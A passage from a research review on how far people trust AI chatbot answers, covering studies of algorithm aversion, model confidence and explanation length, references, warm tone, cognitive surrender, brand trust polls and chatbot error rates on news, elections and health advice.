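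Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion shrinks in more realistic studies, but the evidence for this is weaker. Aversion was −0.16 in studies that paid people according to their choices and −0.22 in the rest, and it was −0.14 in studies that observed real behaviour and −0.23 in those that did not. But it was slightly larger in field settings than elsewhere (−0.25 against −0.21), and none of these three differences is significant on its own. Li and colleagues also found clearly higher acceptance when participants could earn more by doing well. But in their full model, acceptance was lower in studies of behaviour than in studies of attitudes. Paying people to be accurate probably makes them more willing to use a machine, but it is too early to say that aversion is a product of artificial experiments.

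The meta-analyses also contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured physical robots more than disembodied algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far strongest towards robots, at −0.83. That figure rests on 13 effect sizes, and meta-analyses that select and classify studies differently can easily produce different results for such a small group.

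They also agree that people object less to an AI that advises than to one that acts, and this point matters more for chatbots. Zehnle and colleagues found an aversion of −0.28 to highly autonomous systems and almost none (−0.05) to systems with limited autonomy. In Li and colleagues' full model, an AI that carried out decisions scored a third of a standard deviation lower than one that only gave advice. By this distinction, people would object less to a chatbot that answers questions than to an agent that sends emails or spends money.

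### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

The best way to find out whether people are changing is to repeat one experiment over several years. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) comes close, with a second wave added before its February 2026 revision. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 short news articles in Japanese. People wrote ten of them, GPT-2 (an early language model) wrote ten, and GPT-2 continued the other ten from human-written openings. For each article, students estimated what percentage was human-written, saw another estimate, and then gave a final answer. They earned money for accuracy.

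In the first wave, in November 2023 and October 2024, 45 students got advice from ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and 42 got other students' first estimates. The second wave, in 2025, had 133 new students. Some repeated the ChatGPT condition, some got advice from 11 academic linguists, and the rest saw estimates from students in the first wave.

| Source of advice | Weight of advice, 2023–24 | Weight of advice, 2025 | Accuracy of the advice |
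|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.592 | 0.505 | 0.72 |
| Linguists | not tested | 0.551 | 0.69 |
| Other students | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.72 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the size of the error, as a fraction of the scale. For example, an estimate of 70% for an article that was 50% human-written scores 0.8. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.60.

In both waves, students gave ChatGPT far more weight than they gave each other. This fits the capability–personalization framework, since spotting machine-written text is an impersonal task that many people expect a machine to do well. Fu and Hanaki tested the linguists only in 2025, when students gave them more weight than ChatGPT, but less than ChatGPT had received in 2023–24. Whether ChatGPT ranks above the linguists therefore depends on which year's ChatGPT figure is used.

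Students thus gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in the later wave, whereas the meta-analyses would lead one to expect more. They had not become less open to advice in general, since the weight they gave other students hardly changed. They also used ChatGPT far more in daily life by 2025, so familiarity did not make them more deferential. Fu and Hanaki suggest that people had changed their minds about whether AI can detect AI-written text, perhaps with reason, as such detectors had by then led to false accusations of cheating against students. But when the researchers asked who would do better at the task, the answers from the two ChatGPT groups did not differ significantly. They had also moved this question from after the task to before it, and each group had fewer than 50 students. A single decline, measured in one laboratory, is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

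The accuracy column is more troubling, because the differences in weight between the sources reflected reputation much more than reliability. ChatGPT's advice was better than the students' by only 0.002 on average, yet it received about 80% more weight. The linguists' advice was the least accurate, and in 2025 it received the most weight. (The linguists, unlike the students, had no financial reason to try hard, but the participants didn't know that.) Participants weren't following advice blindly, since they tended to give more weight to estimates that happened to be good.

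### Whether to use advice, and how far

Vodrahalli and colleagues showed people advice with a human or computer icon. The icon affected whether people used the advice, which the researchers call activation, but not how far they then moved the slider, which the researchers call integration. A person counted as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

Whether participants changed more answers after advice marked with a computer icon or a human icon depended on the task. With paintings, they changed 52.3% of their answers for the computer and 46.0% for the human. The computer also led by about six percentage points when they guessed which city a photo showed or whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. When they had to spot sarcasm in online comments, they changed 39.8% of their answers for the human and 34.0% for the computer. These differences matched participants'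 expectations, on average, that AI would do better than an ordinary person at the first three tasks and worse at spotting sarcasm.

Almost all of the effect of these beliefs was on whether participants used the advice at all. A participant whose belief in the source was one standard deviation stronger had about 28% higher odds of using its advice. Among those who did use it, the belief made practically no difference to how far they moved towards it. So someone who thinks computers are bad at sarcasm tends to ignore the computer's answer rather than move a little way towards it.

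People who ignore good advice miss a chance to be more accurate. In the painting task, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points among people who saw the computer icon and by 7.1 points among those who saw the human one, although the advice was the same. In the sarcasm task, accuracy rose by 3.3 points with either icon.

Fu and Hanaki applied the two-stage model to their own data and found a less clear division between the stages. The source of the advice and the students' beliefs about it affected both whether students used the advice and how far they moved towards it. When the advice was far from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the way. Students seem to have taken a large disagreement as a sign that they were wrong, without fully accepting the other answer.

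Professionals may care less about the source. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers in response to advice from an AI and 29.8% in response to advice from a human. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use any advice, much like the professional forecasters who lost accuracy by neglecting an algorithm. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest preference for either source.

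In most of these experiments, advice arrived as a number or a short fixed text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that a conversation gives people much more to judge by. It can reveal whether the adviser is competent, but the adviser can also use it to persuade them through rhetoric and appeals to authority. The two stages may also be more separate in a chat, because people who have chosen to ask a chatbot have already gone some way towards using its answer and mostly have to decide how much of it to accept.

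## What in an AI's answer makes it sound authoritative?

People believe an AI's answer more when it is longer, expresses more certainty or lists references, even when these features have nothing to do with whether it is right. Stated certainty seems to have the largest effect. References have a small one, and the evidence that a friendly tone matters is weak. A model's internal calculations indicate fairly well whether its answer is right, but its ordinary explanations convey little of this. Readers could judge answers better if the wording reflected that information.

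### How well people can judge an answer from its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each letter, and its confidence is the probability of the letter it picks. For short-answer trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

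In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The researchers then computed two measures for both the people and the models. The first, calibration error, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. They sorted answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

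calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 answers, and 36 of them (60%) are right. She is 50% confident in 40 others, and 18 of those (45%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's.

The second measure is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer received more confidence. This share, called the AUC (area under the curve), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If following an answer counts as high confidence and ties count as half, Ana from the earlier example scores 0.55 and Ben 0.85. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus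 people's.

| Model and questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

People therefore did only slightly better than Ana. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', mostly because they overestimated how often the models were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments their error was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

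This overestimate is probably smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and participants had no way of knowing this. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so the same confidence in them could be justified. Participants' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because the errors a more accurate model still makes are no easier to spot.

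### Length and stated certainty

In a second experiment, with 179 other participants, the models' explanations expressed one of three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) and came in three lengths. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The briefest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

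People became more confident with each step up in an answer's stated certainty or length. But longer explanations, of about a hundred words, did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers assigned the stated certainty in this experiment regardless of whether the model was likely to be right. They then estimated the effect of matching it to the model's internal confidence. For each question, they worked out whether that confidence corresponded to "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and kept only the estimates of participants who had happened to see that wording. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models.

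This simulated result is promising, but no participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently informative, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to rely on such wording or stop noticing it. UC Irvine (2025), where the research took place, noted that chatbots did not add such wording automatically.

People also did not make better decisions when they got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They mostly didn't know the subject, so matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise their accuracy. If a chatbot tells the woman with high blood pressure that it isn't sure about ibuprofen, she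 still needs a pharmacist or a leaflet to get the right answer.

### References and other marks on the page

References seem a better reason to believe an answer than its length, because a reader can look them up. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how references affect trust in a study of 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers that Google's AI search had given to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. They rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

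Clickable references raised trust by 0.091 points, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. This is much smaller than the usual gap between advice credited to a doctor and advice credited to an AI. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

When Li and Aral replaced a working link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.021 points, which was not significant. They conclude that references increase trust whether or not they are valid. But this was a mild test, because they changed only one link per answer. People may have missed the one bad link, and might still trust an answer less if its whole list of sources were invented.

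References also significantly raised trust in an answer that Google had actually gotten wrong. Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are policies against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers, so most of them probably didn't open the links.

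Other additions had larger effects. Some participants saw a line with the percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful. The researchers picked this number at random, yet trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

Another group saw answers with statements highlighted in green if Google had supposedly found similar content, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The colours were related to accuracy, because the researchers had looked for conflicting evidence before marking a claim orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.338 points below answers with both colours. If each version appeared on about half the answers, these figures imply that the two-colour version left trust almost unchanged and the orange-only version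 lowered it by about a third of a point. Li and Aral, however, conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low certainty.

The experiment also tested an AI against a search engine, a comparison missing from the research on source labels. Some participants saw the same text laid out as an ordinary Google result and were told that AI had not written it. They trusted it 0.043 points more than the AI version, but this difference disappeared under a stricter statistical test. They were also somewhat more willing to share it with a friend (by 0.141 points). So the AI label seems to reduce trust and willingness to share only a little when the alternative is a search engine.

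### Conversational form and a warm tone

There is less evidence on whether a conversation is more convincing than a page of text. In the German sunscreen experiment, readers found the live-chat format more objective than the static one. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. They were also worse at noticing inaccuracies in the conversation.

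Yazan and his co-authors tested the effect of a warm tone. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. For each participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with a friendly offer to continue.

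The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), which the paper presents as evidence that warmth increases overreliance. But it also nearly doubled the odds that they would agree with a right one (p = 0.057). Warmth may just make people more likely to agree with any answer, or it may have no effect, since the result for all answers together was not significant. People with the warm chatbot were also not significantly less accurate. Participants rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than the neutral one (5.66 versus 4.78 out of 7).

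The paper also cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. Together, these results make it plausible that warmth increases trust, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

### When people can check the answer

Outside experiments, anyone who doubts a chatbot can open a search engine, so Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside the chatbot and let people consult any other website or AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

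People still depended heavily on the chatbot. The odds that they would choose the correct answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. (Nobody answered without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done alone.)

Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. People were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, and a warm tone made no detectable difference. They did open web pages more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but these judgements were often mistaken and led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

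The paper calls this trust "prior", but the researchers measured it after the task. Someone who looked up all six answers could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, and then rated chatbots as less trustworthy. So low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it. The large differences in people's checking habits don't depend on this measure, but people who agree to install a tracking extension may not be typical.

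Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate either. This may be because the researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that were common in search results. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A 2001 study showed this in bottlenose dolphins, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly say elephants were first. If the chatbot said elephants, a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. Searching should help more with questions that most websites answer correctly.

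People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more of these tools, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who consults a second AI. The researchers recommend asking another AI, but this evidence is too weak to support that advice.

### Following a confident explanation of a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They studied it using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

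In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. About two thirds could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
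| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who opened the chat followed the chatbot's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Without a chatbot, participants got more than half the puzzles wrong, and many presumably made the same mistakes.

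The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, though it includes puzzles people answered without opening the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people consulted it. By the same calculation, its right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% without it), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their accuracy rose by less than their confidence, so their overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26.

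A later experiment with 450 people suggests that some of this deference comes from a lack of effort. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, but they still followed more than half. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback.

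As in the search experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, but again the researchers measured trust after the task. Following the chatbot could also make sense for people who expected it to solve puzzles better than they could. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use.

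### Did fluent writing use to be a sign of expertise?

One explanation for these results is that readers still treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, a rule that used to work. Before language models, writing a long, orderly explanation of how two drugs interact took time and usually some knowledge. Fluency was what economists call a costly signal, one that is hard to produce without the quality it indicates.

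Suppose 50 of 100 writers know their subject. Of those 50, 40 can write a fluent explanation, but only 10 of the other 50 can. A reader who finds a fluent explanation can be 80% confident that its writer knows the subject. Now suppose all 100 use a chatbot to write. Every explanation is fluent, and the chance that the person behind one knows the subject falls to 50%. A reader who still assumes 80% will be 30 points too confident. A chatbot answering on its own creates the same problem if it writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

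The results on length fit this argument, but they could also be explained without it. Steyvers and colleagues point to earlier research in which longer peer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained no more information. If readers already gave length too much credit when people did the writing, AI has made that weakness easier to exploit by making long text easy to produce. The results on references fit the argument too, since someone who cites sources has usually read something, but references had only a small effect on trust.

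Stated certainty fits this explanation less well, because anyone can write "I am sure". Certainty is informative in people because those who are confidently wrong later lose credibility. Warmth doesn't fit at all, because being cheerful never took expertise. If warmth does make people agree more, a more likely reason is that they go along more readily with someone they like.

The argument also implies that people who use AI often should be the first to abandon the old rule. Li and Aral found no sign of this for references, which raised trust about equally among frequent and infrequent users. But they collected their data in early 2024, when few people had used these systems for long. Readers also don't prefer every kind of polished writing. In the financial-advice experiment described earlier, they preferred a planner's style to an AI's when the advice was unlabeled.

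None of these experiments isolated fluency. Shaw and Nave include it in their theory as a cause of surrender, but they did not compare a fluent explanation with a clumsy one. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to vary a text's fluency while keeping its content the same, and tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. If readers value fluency because it is hard to produce, fluency should raise their belief less when they are told an AI wrote the text.

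The way developers train chatbots may make the problem worse. They commonly show people several answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers like those. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, this training may teach models to be convincing whether or not their answers are right. The researchers did not test this.

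## Does the name on the model change how far it is trusted?

People say they trust some AI brands much more than others, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether swapping one real brand name for another changes how much people believe the same answer. The closest experiments suggest that a name can change what people think of a system's intentions without changing how much its arguments persuade them.

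A chatbot can carry three kinds of branding at once: the name of the company or model, a professional title, and the name of the organisation that offers it. For example, a hospital might rent the model behind ChatGPT, call it a "virtual pharmacist" and add the hospital's logo. The woman with high blood pressure might then trust its answer about ibuprofen because of OpenAI's reputation, the word "pharmacist", or her trust in the hospital.

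### One model under two names

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) came closest to testing the first kind. In April 2026, 403 US adults debated a chatbot over three rounds of messages, either on whether national security requires some government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Some read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. All of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against each participant's initial view.

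Before the debate, people trusted the Chinese chatbot's honesty and goodwill less than the other chatbot's (d = 0.26), but thought it just as competent. By the end, they had moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 0-to-100 scale, and the label made no significant difference to the size of this shift. They also rated the two chatbots as about equally objective.

The participants had noticed the label, since the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country. The experiment was large enough to make a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. The evidence is weaker for the surveillance topic alone, where a Chinese label seems most likely to matter.

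DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI are invented names with no reputation, so this experiment tested the effect of a country rather than a brand. Two other studies used real names, but neither isolates their effect on people. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. The students saw each model's name with its own answer, so a preference could reflect either the name or the answer.

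*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the model names on texts, but the judges were AI models. Gemini chose its own text as the best 45.3% of the time when the texts had no names, 11.3% when its text was labelled "Gemini", and 51.4% when the same text was labelled "Claude". People may not react this way, but the same design would work with human judges.

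### Which brands people say they trust

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from Morning Consult, a polling company that tracks thousands of brands in more than 40 countries. Respondents rate how far they trust each brand "to do the right thing" on a four-level scale from "a lot" to "not at all", or give no opinion. Morning Consult conducts between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month about each brand in each country.

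The table gives US results for March and April 2026, with net trust calculated from the rounded percentages. The last column compares April 2026 with April 2025.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | +8 | −5.4 |
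| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |
| Character.AI | 21% | 15% | 64% | +6 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | −1.5 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about −2 | −5.5 |

Seven of the ten leading brands lost net trust over the year. Apple Intelligence gained 1.2 points, and only Gemini gained much. Even with 5,000 interviews in each month, a shift of one or two points could be chance, so trust in Copilot, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Apple Intelligence may not have changed.

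Most Americans have no opinion on five of the nine brands in the table, which the net trust scores don't show. Meta AI and Anthropic both score +8, but most people have a view of Meta AI, and those people are fairly evenly divided. Nearly three quarters have no view of Anthropic, and the rest are about twice as likely to trust it as to distrust it. A few months of prominent news could therefore change Anthropic's score a lot.

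The result also depends on whether the pollster names the product or the company. ChatGPT's net trust in the US is +18, twice that of its maker, OpenAI. Perhaps people think of ChatGPT as a useful tool and OpenAI as a powerful company.

Some of the trust in a chatbot probably comes from its parent company's older products. Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, and Laughlin thinks this helps explain Gemini's fast rise there. But a familiar parent company can also reduce trust. A larger share of Americans distrust Meta AI than distrust any other brand in the table. It is also the only one of these brands that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about, probably because they know Facebook.

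Net trust in ChatGPT varies far more between countries than net trust varies between these brands within the US. It runs from 80.4 in Nigeria to 3.0 in Canada, with the UK at 11.2. The product is much the same everywhere, and English is widely used in both Nigeria and Canada, so reliability can hardly explain the 77-point gap. More likely, the countries differ in their hopes for technology, in who answers the surveys, and in how people tend to answer them.

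### National identity and trust in China

Chinese users who know both a domestic and a foreign chatbot tend to trust the domestic one slightly more. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, mostly young students, who had all recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek barely higher than ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50 on a five-point scale). The gap was wider for emotional trust (3.44 against 3.18), which included willingness to share feelings and ideas with the chatbot.

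Most of this advantage came from people who trusted the Chinese government's handling of AI. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek led by 0.43 points on emotional trust and 0.19 on competence. Among those with low trust, DeepSeek led by 0.09 on emotional trust and was level on competence. The survey compared two products, so some of the gap could reflect how well each worked in Chinese. But quality alone would not explain why the gap depends so much on people's view of the government.

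In both the American experiment and the Chinese survey, a model's origin affected whether people thought it meant well more than whether they thought it worked. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* helps explain why, using interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen of them strongly preferred Chinese tools, and their reasons mostly concerned where their data would go and national pride, and seldom performance.

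Some of the same people trusted ChatGPT more on certain topics. One graduate student used DeepSeek because she feared ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But she trusted ChatGPT more with complaints about her university, because the Chinese government would not see them. A lawyer who asked about the Chinese government's shortcomings got only template answers from Chinese models, whereas ChatGPT gave specific criticisms. This variation in trust by topic is an example of what Lee and See describe as specificity, and a single score for each brand hides it.

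### Does brand trust track accuracy?

Trusting some brands more than others would make sense if those brands made fewer mistakes. Product comparison tests provide no evidence that people trust the more accurate brands more, but these tests are also a poor basis for ranking brands.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. For Gemini the figure was 76%, more than twice the rate of any other product, mainly because of poor sourcing. Yet Gemini was the only leading brand that gained much trust in the US in the year to April 2026.

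A test before the US midterm elections in November 2026 ranked AI products in a different order. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the test, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned and which covered 151,872 answers from seven products. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong roughly one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors, so Gemini, the worst performer on news, was not one of the two worst here.

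Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website. Either way, one brand name can cover a website, an app and a model built into other companies' products, and these may answer the same question differently. They also change quickly. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

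Americans' trust does not match these error rates. Copilot's net trust (+21) is slightly higher than ChatGPT's (+18), but it was wrong more than twice as often. However, three products are too few to establish a pattern, and Morning Consult asks whether a brand will do the right thing, not whether its answers are accurate. Someone could distrust a company because of how it treats its workers and still trust its chatbot to give the correct closing time for the polls.

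A chatbot's accuracy on one subject is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Looking up a congressional district, for example, is a different skill from knowing that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. Voting rules differ by place and change between elections, so a chatbot's accuracy on them depends heavily on whether it searches the web and what it finds. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested this for the Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, using more than 3,000 guides that covered addresses in every US county. The six chatbots failed to identify an address's congressional district 48% of the time. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

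Even on elections, the figures depend on what counts as a mistake. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones, and found that nearly a third of answers about voting were one or the other.

Testing chatbots in only one field could mislead people who use them for another. Suppose chatbot A gets 30% of voting questions and 5% of drug questions wrong, while chatbot B gets 10% and 15% wrong. The woman with high blood pressure asks 19 questions about drugs for every one about voting. She would get a wrong answer about 6% of the time from A and 15% of the time from B, but she would have chosen B if she had relied on a test of voting questions.

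A gap between one error in ten and one in three is large enough to affect which product a voter should use, so people need not ignore names. But people need information about how a particular version does on a particular kind of question, and a brand's general reputation doesn't provide it.

### Does it help to call a chatbot a nurse?

A professional title seems to add little to an AI's credibility. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports an experiment from July 2025 in which 1,502 US adults read health advice for fictional patients. One patient asked whether to eat eggs while lowering her cholesterol, another whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort, and a third whether to freeze her eggs. Participants read that the advice came from a registered nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose AI not built for clinical use.

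| Source named | Credibility of advice (1–5) | Should the patient take it? (1–4) | Competence of source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The first two columns cover the questions about eggs and chest discomfort. The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT on any of these ratings. One possible reason is that the title added some credibility, but ChatGPT's fame added as much. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no unnamed general chatbot. But the small experiment by Teigen and colleagues, which did compare unnamed AIs, found no significant benefit from medical training either. A simpler explanation is that "nurse" reassures people because it implies a licence and someone accountable for mistakes, which it doesn't imply when it describes software.

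The title did matter to one group, people who were sceptical of medicine and agreed, for instance, that they understood their health better than most doctors. They rated the AI nurse as more competent than other people did (a correlation of 0.18), but their scepticism was not significantly related to how they rated the competence of ChatGPT or the human nurse. The researchers suggest that an AI nurse appeals to them because it seems to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment.

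This effect is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. On these correlations, somebody one standard deviation more sceptical than average would still rate the human nurse as more competent than the AI nurse, at about 5.5 compared with 5.1. All the advice was accurate, even when it sounded odd, so the experiment does not show whether a medical title makes people more likely to accept a dangerous mistake.

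Older research found that descriptions had clearer effects. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) changed only what a decision-making system was called, in two studies with 397 and 622 people. The term affected how complex the system seemed to people and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. They published this before ChatGPT, when "AI" was a vaguer idea to most people, so the effects of particular words may have changed since.

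In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people, before they talked to a mental health chatbot, that it was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. People who believed it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger when the chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early language model, than when it followed simple scripted rules, perhaps because a more flexible conversation left more room for people to see what they expected. Newer models are more flexible still, but the effect may not have grown, since people now also bring their own experience of chatbots.

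### The organisation's logo

Many organisations now put their own name on a model they rent. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) studied a German university that had done this. Its chatbot had the university's logo and colours but ran by default on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Of the 526 students and staff who answered the survey in spring 2025, 116 regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT, and rated each on five-point scales.

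These people trusted the university's chatbot more (3.60 against 3.08) and had noticed fewer invented facts in it (3.23 against 3.85). They also worried much less about privacy (2.38 against 3.61), which had some basis, since the university kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU.

The researchers found no such basis for the difference in noticed errors. They gave both chatbots 50 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The university's version got 25 wrong and ChatGPT got 19 wrong, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that the university's chatbot was worse, but it gives no reason to think it was better. On a much larger test of recognising false answers, the two did about equally well.

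The gap in trust between the university's chatbot and ChatGPT was no wider among people who trusted the university more, which suggests that the university's reputation did not raise trust in its chatbot. Those people trusted both chatbots more, which may only mean that some people are more trusting in general. The gap in trust also disappeared when the researchers compared people who used only the university's chatbot with people who used only ChatGPT, although the gap in noticed errors remained.

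The two chatbots differed in other ways that could explain why people noticed fewer errors in the university's version. People used that version almost entirely for work and study, but used ChatGPT more often and for private matters too. ChatGPT also had a permanent line under the chat box warning that it could make mistakes, whereas the university displayed its warning only on the login page. Hannig and colleagues think that the lack of a constant reminder, along with the university's branding, may have made people less alert to errors. Neither the logo nor the warning was randomly assigned, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

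## Do disclaimers make people rely on AI more wisely?

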